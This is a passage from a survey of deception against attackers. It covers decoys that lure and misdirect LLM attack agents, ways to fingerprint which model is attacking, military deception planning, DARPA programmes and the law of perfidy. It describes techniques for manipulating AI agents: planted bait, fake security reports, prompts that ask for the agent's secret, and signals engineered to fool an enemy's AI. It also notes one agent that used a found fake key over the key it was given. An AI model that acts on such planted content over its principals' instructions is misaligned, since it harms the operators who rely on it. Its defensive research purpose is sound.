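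One of the five studies is Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues' *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* (2026). Thirty-three experienced hackers each attacked two versions of a network. Each version had two recently updated servers, one of which also ran implausibly old software with a known weakness. An attacker who considered how rarely such software appears on an updated machine should suspect a lure. In one version, the suspicious server also held about 20 files that resembled the data the attacker wanted.

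This design is better than GAMBiT's in one respect, because it compares each hacker's performance in both versions, presented in a random order. Bhat and colleagues found that the hackers performed significantly worse when the decoy files were present. But both versions contained the out-of-place software and differed only in the decoy files, so the drop in performance shows the effect of adding the files and doesn't by itself show that base-rate neglect caused it.

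To link the drop to the bias, Bhat and colleagues also looked for signs of susceptibility in what each hacker did. They planned to compare these signs with a standard questionnaire and with how much each person's performance fell. This could show whether the company can identify susceptible attackers, but not whether identifying them improves the defence. The software looked for the signs only after each session, so what it found could not have influenced which files anyone saw. Bhat and colleagues present it as an advantage that the lure can be used without predicting an attacker's susceptibility.

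A defender outside the laboratory would also have more trouble building the partner model. Real intruders don't fill in questionnaires, and Cranford and colleagues point out that it is hard to attribute a series of attacks to one person. They suggest that a defender who can't follow an individual could adapt the deception to a group of attackers, or to all the attacks in a certain period. The defender could still respond to recent behaviour, but cautious and reckless intruders would see the same warnings.

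## Decoys for AI attackers

The GAMBiT exercises aimed decoys at people, but an intruder may now be a language-model agent. In such an agent, the model selects the next action, and a surrounding program, called the harness, runs the commands and returns the results. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots, that these agents are the best targets for decoys run by a language model, because simple attack scripts don't justify the expense and skilled people notice too many inconsistencies.

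Defenders can also practise on copies of an AI attacker, which they can't do with a person. *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), by Tracebit, which sells decoys, reports 773 test attacks by seven models.

### What tempts models and what tempts people

*Honeyquest* (2024) introduced a questionnaire that measures how tempting a decoy is. People look at file listings, web traffic and similar material, and say which lines they would attack and which look like traps. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) put such questions to 21 language models and compared their answers with those of 47 professional security testers.

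| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to attack a trap | 78.5% | 37% |
| Correctly picked out a real weakness | 77.6% | 44% |
| Change in attacks on real weaknesses when a trap was nearby | No significant change | 22% fewer |

Bait attracts models even more than it attracts people. Models chose conspicuous passwords and keys 83 to 100 percent of the time. But they chose traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, so they may have marked anything that looked attackable. Marking a line in a questionnaire carries no risk, whereas a real attacker who touches a trap may get caught.

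Models also attacked things they had called traps. When a model's written reasoning identified a trap, the model went on to attack one 73 percent of the time. This figure may overstate how often models knowingly attacked traps. In one published example, Kimi K2.5 correctly called two lines bait, then attacked a third without recognising that it was also a trap.

A model that knowingly attacks a trap holds no false belief about it. A tripwire still works on such a model. For example, a fake password that raises an alarm when anyone tries it works just as well on an intruder who suspects it is fake.

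Distraction seems to carry over less well from people to AI models. People who saw a trap paid less attention to the real weakness beside it, while the models marked both. However, hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model gave one reply to one prompt, without tools or memory. A live agent has limited time, and a decoy that requires work can use it up. In one of Tracebit's tests, agents running the model GLM 5.3 encountered encrypted material planted to waste their effort. All ten still reached a real objective, but they took 31 minutes on average to reach the first one, instead of 4.

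AI attackers also have new weaknesses. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky designed decoys around models' biases, their limited memory and the way they break text into pieces. Decoys of the last kind would have no effect on a person.

### Separating deception from repair

A defence often fixes a weakness and adds a decoy at the same time, so it is easy to credit the decoy with the benefit of the fix. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the two effects with a control that had the fix but no decoy. The target was a mock records service whose debugging page leaked a real access key. A small language model with 4 billion parameters attacked it 20 times in each of three conditions.

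| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Records stolen | Attacker locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened, with deception | A fake key that raised an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The middle row shows that closing the leak was enough to prevent all 20 thefts. Without that row, the deception would appear to have prevented them. The fake key added a way to detect the attacker, which let the service lock it out.

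In the control, hardening left no thefts for the deception to prevent, so the experiment couldn't have found a further preventive benefit. A decoy might still help against a weakness that the defender doesn't know about and so can't close.

A decoy would have to be in the right place, though. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and put decoys elsewhere on the service. A model with 9.7 billion parameters took the real key and exported the records in six requests, without touching a decoy. The trial ran only one session for each of two kinds of deception, but it shows that an agent with a working route has no reason to explore.

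A fake key can also catch a legitimate agent. In a trial with several agents, one had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one it found instead, and was locked out. Defenders usually treat any contact with a decoy as strong evidence of an intruder, because honest users have no reason to touch it. That evidence is weaker when some honest users are AI agents that pick up whatever looks useful. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute lockout in these tests.

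### Decoys that respond to the agent

Fixed decoys can fail because they don't fit what the agent is trying to do. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 fixed decoys around 15 vulnerable web applications and let agents running four models attack. The agents ignored six, which were unrelated to their current theory of how to get in. They dropped five after one or two checks and passed over the other two because they had already found stronger evidence of a real weakness.

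AgentSnare builds its decoy during the attack. When the attacking agent asks for a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model generates one that fits what the agent has done so far. A separate program records every made-up fact, so a password the agent finds in one file still works ten commands later.

The researchers trained the small model on simulated attacks. At each step, they generated several possible inventions, simulated the attacker's reaction to each, and kept the one most likely to hold the attacker's interest. The small model thus learned a partner model of sorts from the simulated reactions.

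Each of the four models attacked each application, making 60 pairs, and had three attempts.

| Defence | Pairs in which the attacker broke into the real application |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed decoys | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie, a decoy computer with fixed contents | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd, which adapts its replies | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 |

About half of the agents' actions went to AgentSnare's decoy, and 89.5 percent of their claims of success rested on fake evidence from it.

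Tests with a fifth model suggest that consistency and training both contributed. It broke into six of the 15 applications when they were undefended, none when AgentSnare protected them, and three when AgentSnare had not been trained on simulated reactions. When a larger model invented the decoys, removing the record of earlier inventions raised the number of break-ins from one to four. With only 15 applications, differences of three could be due to chance.

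The training used a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the simulated attacker, and this model was not among the attackers in the tests. AgentSnare therefore relies on general patterns in how AI agents react and a log of the current attacker's actions, without needing to identify the attacker's model.

Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, got a weaker result with a decoy that makes its false replies more enticing as the agent shows more interest. They tested eight attack programs, each with two models and three runs per model. The agents reached the real target in 46 of 48 runs without a defence, 44 with a fixed false reply, 43 with replies that escalated on a fixed schedule, and 38 with AgentTrap. Responding to the agent's behaviour protected the target in five more runs than the fixed schedule did, a difference that could be due to chance.

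Differences between their targets may explain much of the gap between AgentSnare and AgentTrap. AgentTrap's agents almost always found the real weakness when it was undefended, while AgentSnare's found it in about half the pairs. An agent that quickly finds a real way in has less need to try a decoy, as in Ghifiardi's earlier trial.

AgentTrap's results also differ greatly between agents, which the average doesn't show. Two of the eight programs, CAI and PentestAgent, account for six of the eight successful attacks it prevented. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these two programs went from succeeding in five of six runs to none. Three other programs using the same model succeeded in all nine runs. Susceptibility therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and program.

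AgentTrap is also designed to get the agent to reveal a secret from its own side, which happened in nine of the 48 runs, all with CAI or PentestAgent. Claude models running in three of the other programs recognised the request as a trick and refused. Another program, Strix, keeps the secret where its attack tools can't reach it, so its agent couldn't have revealed it even if it had believed the request.

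### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare and AgentTrap leave the real application within reach and rely on the agent preferring the decoy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead moves the attacker to an isolated copy of the application. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code, predicts where attackers will probe, and designs decoy pages and fake credentials. A router monitors each visitor, and if one responds to a decoy or attacks a predicted place, the router sends all of that visitor's later requests to the copy.

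| Attacker and tasks | Break-ins without the defence | Break-ins with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used in the design | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. Its exploits often still worked, but the defence had diverted them to the copy, where they were harmless. They succeeded there in 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones.

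It is less clear how much of the protection came from deceiving ARTEX. In 28 of the 51 valid runs, the router identified ARTEX because ARTEX attacked a predicted place, which is ordinary intrusion detection. Bait revealed it in the other 23. Roh and colleagues also didn't test a router that simply blocks the same visitors, which might have protected the application equally well. Ghifiardi's control addresses this problem. The copy might still be better than blocking, because it keeps the attacker busy and may mislead its operator. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs.

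Another version adds new decoys to the copy during the attack and has stricter rules for identifying attackers. With it, Opus broke in once instead of five times, but the difference wasn't significant, and ARTEX already had no break-ins. The new decoys appear only once the attacker is on the copy, so they could hardly have improved protection. They might have produced more false reports, but that difference wasn't significant either.

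### Working out which model is attacking

If susceptibility depends on the model and the harness, a defender benefits from knowing which ones it faces. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services to identify both. The agent has to complete ordinary-looking steps to get credentials, and those steps reveal information about it.

In one step, the service asks the agent to name its model, as if it needed the name to connect. In another, it asks for a short piece of writing, such as a note explaining a system change. Models differ in wording and layout, so the defender can compare the note with samples from known models. The service identifies the harness by observing how the agent's software handles routine events, such as a reply that takes too long.

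The declared name alone identified the right model out of 15 candidates in 84 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the service. Writing style alone identified it in about half, compared with 7 percent for guessing. Using the name when it seemed valid and the style otherwise identified it in 90 to 92 percent. A separate test identified the right harness out of four in 92 percent of runs.

Agents can lie about their names. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the accuracy of identifying them by name fell from 95 to 8 percent, while the accuracy of identifying them by writing style fell only from 81 to 77 percent. The method that combined names and style recovered to 79 percent when the defender trusted a name only if it had samples of that model's writing. This worked because the defender had no samples for any of the three false names.

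Identifying the model behind an AI attacker is like estimating a person's susceptibility. Two agents with the same model and harness should behave much more alike than two people with similar backgrounds, so a defender can use results from test attacks as a partner model. Pasquini and colleagues identify the model but don't use that information to choose a decoy.

AgentTrap's results suggest when this would be useful. Suppose that asking an agent for its secret might expose the decoy, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it works at least 40 percent of the time. It worked in 9 of 48 runs, or 19 percent, so a defender who can't tell agents apart shouldn't try. A defender who can should try it only on CAI with either of its models and on PentestAgent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where it worked in eight of nine runs. (This overstates the benefit, because the same few runs serve both to choose the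 targets and to measure success.)

A tripwire, such as a fake password, is worth planting even if the defender doesn't know which model is attacking. Fake passwords cost almost nothing, and even the most resistant model in Prinos and colleagues' comparison chose to attack 61 percent of the traps.

### Forewarned attackers

The main objection to all these defences is that attackers will learn to expect them. Pasquini and colleagues cite a system that recognised open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when it was prompted about them and in 19 percent when it was not. This is a serious problem for any estimate of susceptibility based on unsuspecting agents.

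But an agent that recognises standard honeypots, which anybody can study in advance, may still fall for a decoy built for one application. AgentSnare was tested against the same system, running GPT-5.4. The forewarned agent still spent 40 percent of its actions on the decoy, about the same as an ordinary agent with the same model. It did become more careful about what it believed, as the share of its success claims that rested on fake evidence fell from 96.5 to 77.6 percent. It broke into none of the 15 applications, but this is weak evidence that the decoys protected them, because it broke into only three when they were undefended.

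The attackers in Roh and colleagues' study were also partly forewarned. They were told to distrust convenient shortcuts, but not that a honeypot was present. ARTEX still reported planted secrets as genuine, while Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted one in 80 runs. Such a warning may protect some agents much better than others, although these two also differed in their software and exact instructions.

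Suspicion can also hurt the attacker, because an agent that avoids everything suspicious will avoid some real targets. According to hrbrmstr, an earlier Tracebit study found that telling AI attackers about possible decoys sharply reduced their success. In later tests, Tracebit exploited this suspicion with a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. Four of the seven models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only 2 of 40 with it. Like the suspicious seeker in the corridor game, these agents lost because they expected a trick. An attacker that also distrusted the report would not be fooled, so the defender again has to judge how suspicious the attacker is.

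### How long an estimate lasts

Estimates of susceptibility go out of date when models change. In Prinos and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked 92 percent of the traps, Opus 4.7 attacked 77 percent and Opus 4.8 attacked 73 percent. The rate also fell from 82 percent for GPT-5.4 to 72 percent for GPT-5.5, but it rose from 61 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92 percent for the later Kimi K2.5. The comparison appeared in July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were available by November.

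Tracebit says more capable models have been harder to deceive. OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in eight of ten runs with all nine of Tracebit's techniques in place, while four of the other models never did. Tracebit also expects its research to end up in models' training data, which could make future models wary of the same tricks. Pasquini and colleagues call deception a depreciating asset because each use makes a technique more widely known.

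An old estimate is useful as long as it still leads to the right decision. The drop from 92 to 73 percent over three versions of Claude Opus doesn't change whether a defender should plant a fake password. The success of the request for a secret depends much more on the model. The request worked in all three of PentestAgent's runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but only one of three with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it would be likely to fail if an attacker switched from Flash to Pro.

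A defender can quickly start identifying a new model, because this takes only a few samples of the model's writing. Measuring the model's susceptibility takes longer. Tracebit ran about ten attacks for each model and technique, but if three of ten attacks succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The defender also has to repeat the tests when the harness changes, since the same model can be easy to deceive in one harness and hard in another.

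However, attackers don't all upgrade at once. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it for years, and old estimates should still apply to it if the harness hasn't changed. A defender who can identify the model will know when to use those estimates.

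## Military programmes and proposals

Military planners have long tried to judge how susceptible an enemy commander is to deception, and armed forces have paid for some of the research on machines that deceive. But a research grant, a suggested use or an announced programme doesn't show that any such system is in service.

### How the US Army plans a deception

*Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) appears to be the U.S. Army's newest public manual on the subject. It defines the target as the enemy decision maker with the authority to do what the planners want. In its see-think-do sequence, the target sees evidence, interprets it, and acts on it. These steps match the three probabilities that make up susceptibility, *s*. Planners work through them backwards, starting with what they want the enemy to do.

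In an example from the U.S. Army's older *Battlefield Deception*, the attackers want to cross one of two bridges that the enemy controls. They want the enemy's regimental commander to move his reserves from Hill 456 to Hill 123 at least two hours before the attack, so he has to believe that the attackers will cross at bridge A and make for Hill 123. The planners then decide what he needs to see, which might be troops gathering near bridge A.

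The 2019 manual has ten planning steps. The last column of this table is an assessment made for this reference, not the Army's.

| Step | What planners do | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objective | Decide what the enemy should do | Little, since the commander has to choose |
| 2. Target | Find the decision maker and study how that person thinks | Sort intelligence and estimate probabilities |
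| 3. Perceptions | Decide what the target has to believe | Predict which beliefs would lead to the desired action |
| 4. Evidence | Choose what to show and how to show it | Compare false signals, as the hide-and-seek robot did |
| 5. Story | Write down what the enemy should conclude | Draft the story and look for contradictions |
| 6. Schedule | Set the time and place of each event | Most of the work |
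| 7. Security | Hide signs of the real plan | Flag evidence that contradicts the story |
| 8. Feedback | Decide which reactions would show that the target believes it | Update the estimates as reactions come in |
| 9. Ending | Plan how to stop without exposing the methods | Draft options |
| 10. Orders | Write the deception into the operation's orders | Draft the text |

The schedule looks like the easiest part to automate because it is mostly arithmetic. Suppose reports take 24 hours to reach the defending commander, he takes 12 hours to decide, and his reserves need six hours to move. To have the reserves gone two hours before the attack, the attackers must show him the evidence 44 hours before it. But the 12 hours is a guess about one man, and the older manual has planners ask whether he is cautious or bold. If he takes 36 hours, the reserves will finish moving 22 hours after the attack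 begins, even if he believes everything he is shown.

Studying the target is the hardest step to automate. Planners collect what they can about a commander's background, personal relationships, known biases and past behaviour in similar situations. A general may have fought only a few battles to learn from, whereas a chatbot can learn from thousands of users. The Army also warns planners against "mirror imaging", the assumption that an enemy thinks as they do. The hiding Rovio robot's model of its seeker relied on the same assumption.

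The Army uses these profiles to tailor deceptions. For an indecisive commander who avoids risk, it recommends creating several plausible threats, so that he delays or spreads out his forces. A strong-minded commander who accepts risk is a better target for evidence that makes him certain of a false conclusion. The second approach requires much more information about how the enemy collects and interprets intelligence.

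What the target already believes is often the most useful thing for a deceiver to know. Magruder's principle, as the Army calls it, is that an existing belief is easier to maintain than to change. Before D-Day, the Allies learned from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler and his senior advisers expected an invasion near Calais, so they reinforced that expectation.

The Army explains the principle by people's tendency to seek confirmation of what they believe, but the principle would also apply to a perfectly rational commander. Suppose some false evidence is three times as likely to appear if the invasion is coming to Calais as if it is going elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, a commander who was 80 percent sure of Calais would become 92 percent sure after seeing it, while one who was 20 percent sure would become only 43 percent sure. A planner can therefore gain a lot from knowing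 a commander's expectations, even without knowing anything about his personality.

The planner also has to allow for suspicion. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft carrying plans to attack Belgium and Holland got lost and made a forced landing in Belgium. The plans were genuine, but the Belgians thought they were part of a deception because they had been so easy to get. The Army concludes that people trust information more when they have had to work for it.

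These historical cases don't show how much a profile adds, because we don't know how the same deceptions would have gone without one. The benefit is also limited because Army doctrine doesn't allow an operation's success to depend on a deception succeeding. The gain, *B*, is whatever the deception adds to a plan that should work without it.

Similar ideas appear outside the Army's manuals. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the doctrine for all the US services, specifies that a target of deception can be a military leader or another valid decision maker. *The Art of Darkness* (Gerwehr, Glenn and colleagues, 2000), a study for the Army by the research organisation RAND, examined deception in cities, both by US forces and against them. The follow-up, *Unweaving the web* (Gerwehr and Glenn, 2002), drew on deception among animals, as Arkin's group later did for its robots.

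### Research grants and suggested uses

The Office of Naval Research funded both the hide-and-seek experiments and the squirrel and bird robots. Arkin proposed that the military could use this work to hide a valuable robot or guard supplies. In Georgia Tech's *Squirrels and Birds Inspire Researchers to Create Deceptive Robots* (2012), he also suggested that a threatened robot might pretend it could fight, because revealing its true abilities could lead to its capture or destruction.

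The bird simulations give only limited support for that suggestion, because bluffing helped the birds by completing a mob, and a robot on its own has no mob. The robot would have to know how much apparent strength would scare off a particular enemy. Arkin presented all these uses as possibilities, and there is no public evidence that the navy adopted any of them.

The public reacted to the research with both jokes and concern. In 2010, Popular Science's *Military Research Teaches Robots How to Deceive Each Other* joked about a race of evil "Decepticons", the villains of the *Transformers* stories, but also said that the ability to hide could be vital for keeping technology and information from an enemy. In 2012, Georgia Tech defended the research by pointing out that deception has always been part of war and that the Army has a manual on it. Arkin acknowledged that serious ethical concerns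 could arise if the ideas spread beyond the military. One of the first uses he and Wagner suggested was a non-military one, to calm a panicking victim during a rescue.

Military money also reaches this kind of research indirectly. *Playing Along* (2026), partly funded by a US defence fellowship for graduate students, trained AI defenders to act as double agents, which model what an attacker believes and then mislead it. The paper tests the defenders only in generated scenarios and takes no position on whether language models should be allowed to mislead other agents. It also warns that someone could use similar training for attackers.

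### DARPA's Theory of Mind notice and Kallisti

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has supported work on theory of mind for some time. Its earlier programme, *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams*, aimed to help AI systems understand their human teammates. In December 2024, DARPA's *Theory of Mind*, a notice about a future programme, proposed an "algorithmic theory of mind" that would model how adversaries see a situation and predict what they will do. Officials would use it to compare ways of deterring adversaries or offering them incentives without causing unwanted escalation.

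The notice also proposed breaking an adversary's strategy into basic components and tracking how their mix changes. For example, a country might start by mostly negotiating, with a little military pressure, then shift towards pressure over several months. A model that assumed a fixed strategy would miss the shift, much as an old estimate of an AI attacker's susceptibility can mislead a defender after the attacker is upgraded.

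DARPA renamed the programme Kallisti. In January 2025, The Sociable's *An algorithmic Apple of Discord* (2025) reported that the phrase "theory of mind" and the aim of deterring adversaries had disappeared from the description. DARPA had restored both by 6 February, when it invited proposals. According to DARPA's *Kallisti* (2025), the software should model what an adversary believes about its surroundings, how it weighs risks and rewards, and which strategies it uses. The purpose is deterrence and compellence (getting an adversary to do something it otherwise wouldn't).

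Kallisti is due to last 30 months, in sprints of 12, 6 and 12 months. Teams must meet each sprint's targets to enter the next. The programme will use only simulated data because real data would not be sufficient for testing, according to a summary of DARPA's answers to possible bidders published with its *Kallisti* listing. The simulated adversaries can behave irrationally and represent generalised cultures.

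Good results in Kallisti would therefore be limited evidence about real opponents. The same is true of the personalised warnings, which Cranford and colleagues tested only in simulation. A generalised culture is also a model of a group, so it might not help predict how one leader would differ from others in the same country.

Keller (2025) reported in *Wanted* that DARPA expected to award several contracts and that proposals were due by 4 April 2025. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence of an award or a result. If work began in October 2025, the first sprint would have ended in October 2026 and the programme would end in April 2028, so the lack of published results is not surprising.

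Other DARPA projects are easy to mistake for Kallisti. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) received money from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, but its contract number dates from the 2023 fiscal year, before the Theory of Mind notice. In April 2026, CoVar (2026) announced a DARPA contract to model how individual decision makers' characteristics affect their choices. That is closer to a partner model of one person, but the company aims to fit AI systems to their users so that the users trust the systems enough to delegate difficult decisions.

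### Could the same model be used to deceive?

Kallisti's published aim is to predict, deter and compel adversaries, and neither the notice nor the public invitation mentions deceiving them. But The Sociable describes the project as an attempt to predict and manipulate adversaries, and asks whether it could become "another Trojan Horse scenario". It gives no evidence that DARPA plans this, though a model built for deterrence could also help someone deceive an adversary.

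Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a country is too weak to resist an attack. The adversary would gain 10 by attacking if the country is weak and lose 10 if it is strong. The expected value is 6 − 4 = +2, so the model predicts an attack. A credible threat that doubles the possible loss changes this to 6 − 8 = −2 and deters the attack. In the model, evidence of strength that lowers the adversary's estimate to 40 percent also deters the attack (4 − 6 = −2), whether the evidence is true or false.

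This model predicts only how the adversary will act on a belief, which is the last of the three probabilities in *s*. A deceiver would also need to know whether the adversary will notice a piece of false evidence and believe it. Army planners work this out by tracing the path of information from the enemy's sensors to the decision maker, including everyone who might reinterpret it on the way. DARPA doesn't mention that kind of analysis in its public description of Kallisti, but it also gave bidders a document that is not public.

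Deception could also weaken deterrence. An adversary that discovers a country faked its strength may not believe that country's next real threat. In the decision rule, this raises *L*, the loss from getting caught, which could be large for a country that relies on threats.

The Sociable also asks whether police or companies might use the algorithms. The Federation of American Scientists notes that US military deception may not target the American public, Congress or news media. This rule doesn't restrict a company that builds similar algorithms.

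### Deceiving an opponent that learns

DARPA's *COMPASS Workshop Agenda* (2025) openly lists deception as a topic, with a talk by Jorge Poveda of the University of California, San Diego, on "stochastic deception" in games between learning algorithms. COMPASS funds new mathematics for defence problems, with up to $300,000 for a year of one person's work.

Each algorithm in these games learns by making small, regular changes to its own action and measuring how its payoff changes. If the payoff rises when the action increases, the algorithm increases the action further. Each player makes its changes at a different frequency so that it can separate their effects from those of the other players' changes. Poveda compared the frequency to a secret key. A deceiver that discovers its target's frequency can change its own action in time with the target, which then mistakes the deceiver's effect on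 the payoff for its own.

For example, suppose the target chooses a number *v*, the deceiver chooses *d*, and the target's payoff is *vd* − *v*². If *d* is 6, the target does best at *v* = 3, where its payoff is 9. Now the deceiver varies *d* at the target's frequency, by half as much and in the same direction. The target's estimate of how its payoff changes with *v* becomes:

apparent slope = (*d* − 2*v*) + 0.5*v*

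With *d* averaging 6, this is zero at *v* = 4, so the target settles there and its average payoff falls to about 8. The deceiver hasn't altered the target's software or sent it a false message. Poveda's deceivers can also slowly adjust the size of their changes until they reach a payoff they chose.

This deception depends entirely on the partner model, which must supply the frequency at which the deceiver varies its action. At another frequency, the effect on the target's estimate would average out to zero, and no mixture of easily produced signals would make up for not knowing the right frequency. But the deceiver needs to know only that one number, and the method works on algorithms that learn in this particular way, whereas a human commander has no such frequency to discover.

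At the same workshop, Tim McDonald of RAND linked this research to influence operations short of open war. He suggested that a deceiver could probe its opponents and use their responses to shift their behaviour, and asked how deception could exploit one side knowing more than the other. These were ideas for applicants, who were free to propose other topics, so the talks aren't evidence that DARPA funded either idea.

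### What armed forces are known to use

Armed forces use decoys, false radio traffic and feints, which don't require a model of any individual. Knowing the enemy's equipment often matters more. An article in Soldier Systems Daily argues that US battalions could disrupt enemy targeting if they understood how the enemy collects information, gave off fewer signals and presented false ones. It calls these measures available but "unexercised", so even tailoring deception to the enemy's equipment, which is simpler than modelling individuals, may be uncommon. The older Army manual also criticised commanders for using little deception.

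AI in an enemy's sensors could change who or what a deception has to fool. Army planners normally treat a sensor as a route to a human decision maker, and anything that interprets the sensor's data on the way as a filter. A program that picks out tanks in drone footage would be a filter, and a decoy would have to fool both the program and the officer who sees its report. If a weapon selects its own targets, the program is also the decision maker, so the decoy has to fool only the program. An army that captured the program could test decoys on it repeatedly, as defenders can with copies of AI attackers.

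DARPA's DISCORD programme seeks AI that can turn live sensor data and simulations into a range of tactical options, using methods such as game theory and theories of behaviour. Charles River Analytics, the ReSCIND contractor, has a separate $9.9 million DARPA contract for AI that helps teams plan complex operations, based on strategic games. The stated purpose of both projects is planning in general, though such systems might eventually suggest deceptions.

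There is no public evidence that any armed force has fielded a system that estimates an individual opponent's susceptibility and chooses a deception to match. The closest public work is the intelligence programme ReSCIND, whose GAMBiT exercises didn't tailor their triggers to individuals.

The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no such system exists, because much of this work would be secret. The tactics of military deception have traditionally been classified, according to Marcec's *Combined Arms Center releases new Army-specific military deception doctrine* (2019). DARPA's 2026 budget request included $974 million (Forecast International, *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization*, 2026) for a part of the budget that HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* describes as funding for classified programmes. Nothing public connects that money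 to deception. For example, if someone thought there was a 10 percent chance that a fielded system exists, and a 20 percent chance that the public would know about it if it did, hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 8 percent.

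## The legal and ethical debate

If an armed force fielded a system that tailored its deceptions to individual opponents, the law of war would limit which false signals it could send. Civilian law is stricter in some ways but permits most deception, so much of the debate about these systems is ethical.

### Ruses and perfidy

The main rule on deception in war is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), 169 states had joined the protocol by April 2010. The United States and Israel have not.

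Article 37 permits ruses. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects them, or requires them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that confidence. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) sets out the treaty's examples, which are pretending to surrender or negotiate, to be wounded or sick, to be a civilian, or to belong to the United Nations or a neutral state.

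A robot that leaves a false trail of muddy tracks is using a ruse. The tracks don't lead the pursuer to believe that anyone has legal protection, so they are lawful even if he follows them into an ambush and dies. They are also lawful if the robot chose mud because this pursuer looks at the floor, since Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions doesn't limit how much a deceiver may know about its target.

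If operators plan for a robot to raise a white flag and then shoot the soldiers who approach, this is a clear case of perfidy. The law protects people who surrender, not equipment, so an army may destroy an empty robot. But the soldiers may think the flag means that a crew or nearby troops are surrendering, and the rule depends on what the deceiver leads them to believe. By the same reasoning, a robot that pretends to have broken down is probably using a ruse, because soldiers have no legal duty to spare a broken machine.

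Article 37 also requires that the deception kill, injure or capture someone. A robot that raises the flag only to get away doesn't meet that requirement, although other rules restrict misuse of the flag of truce. States disagree about whether capture should count. CCDCOE cites the US military's manual on the law of war, which says that feigning protected status to capture an enemy may be lawful. The matching crime at the International Criminal Court covers only killing and wounding, according to the Case Matrix Network.

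### The signal the enemy trusts most

The hardest case is a machine that estimates how the enemy would respond to each false signal and sends the one with the highest expected gain. Some signals are unusually effective because of the law. Soldiers have to hold their fire when they see an ambulance, and most ambulances are real, so the machine would estimate that enemy soldiers are likely to believe a fake one and hold their fire.

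Suppose a convoy has to get past an enemy position, and success is worth 10. The figures are invented.

| False signal | *s* | *sB* | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage netting | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Radio traffic that places the convoy elsewhere | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Medical identification codes | 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 8 |

A machine that compares only the last column will send the medical codes. Its designers could add a penalty for getting caught, but the machine would still choose perfidy whenever the extra gain exceeded the expected penalty. If the chance of getting caught is 20 percent, the penalty has to exceed 20 before the machine chooses the radio traffic. If the chance is 5 percent, the penalty has to exceed 80. Removing protected signals from the machine's options works whatever the chance of getting caught. Obeying the law in this way lowers the expected gain here from 8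 to 4.

Removing protected signals from a machine's options is easy if the machine chooses from a fixed list, as the hide-and-seek robot did, but harder if it can invent signals. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by the legal scholars White, Kwik and Velenczei, describes a transmission that sounds like random noise to people but makes an enemy's AI register a medical convoy. Nobody would have put that noise on a list of protected signals. White and colleagues argue that deliberately engineering such a signal and then exploiting it to attack is the same wrong as displaying a false emblem.

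A partner model that predicts the enemy's beliefs as well as its actions can therefore help a deceiver stay within the law. Suppose the model predicts only whether the enemy will hold fire. Its operators can't use it to distinguish noise that makes a convoy look like an empty road, which is lawful camouflage, from noise that makes it look like an ambulance. If the model also predicted what the enemy would believe, they could use it to rule out the second kind.

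### Can anyone commit perfidy against a machine?

White and colleagues begin with a scenario in which no human is fooled directly. A surveillance system sees a convoy that transmits humanitarian codes, moves like a medical evacuation and matches entries in a protected registry. It recommends holding fire, and a second system accepts the recommendation. The vehicles have no crews. Once close enough, they release attack drones, which kill and injure the defenders.

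Article 37's prohibition of perfidy refers to confidence and belief, and Velenczei argued in 2025 that AI systems have neither. On this view, perfidy against a fully autonomous system is nearly impossible. If a person operates the system remotely, that person can hold the false belief, and the rule applies more easily.

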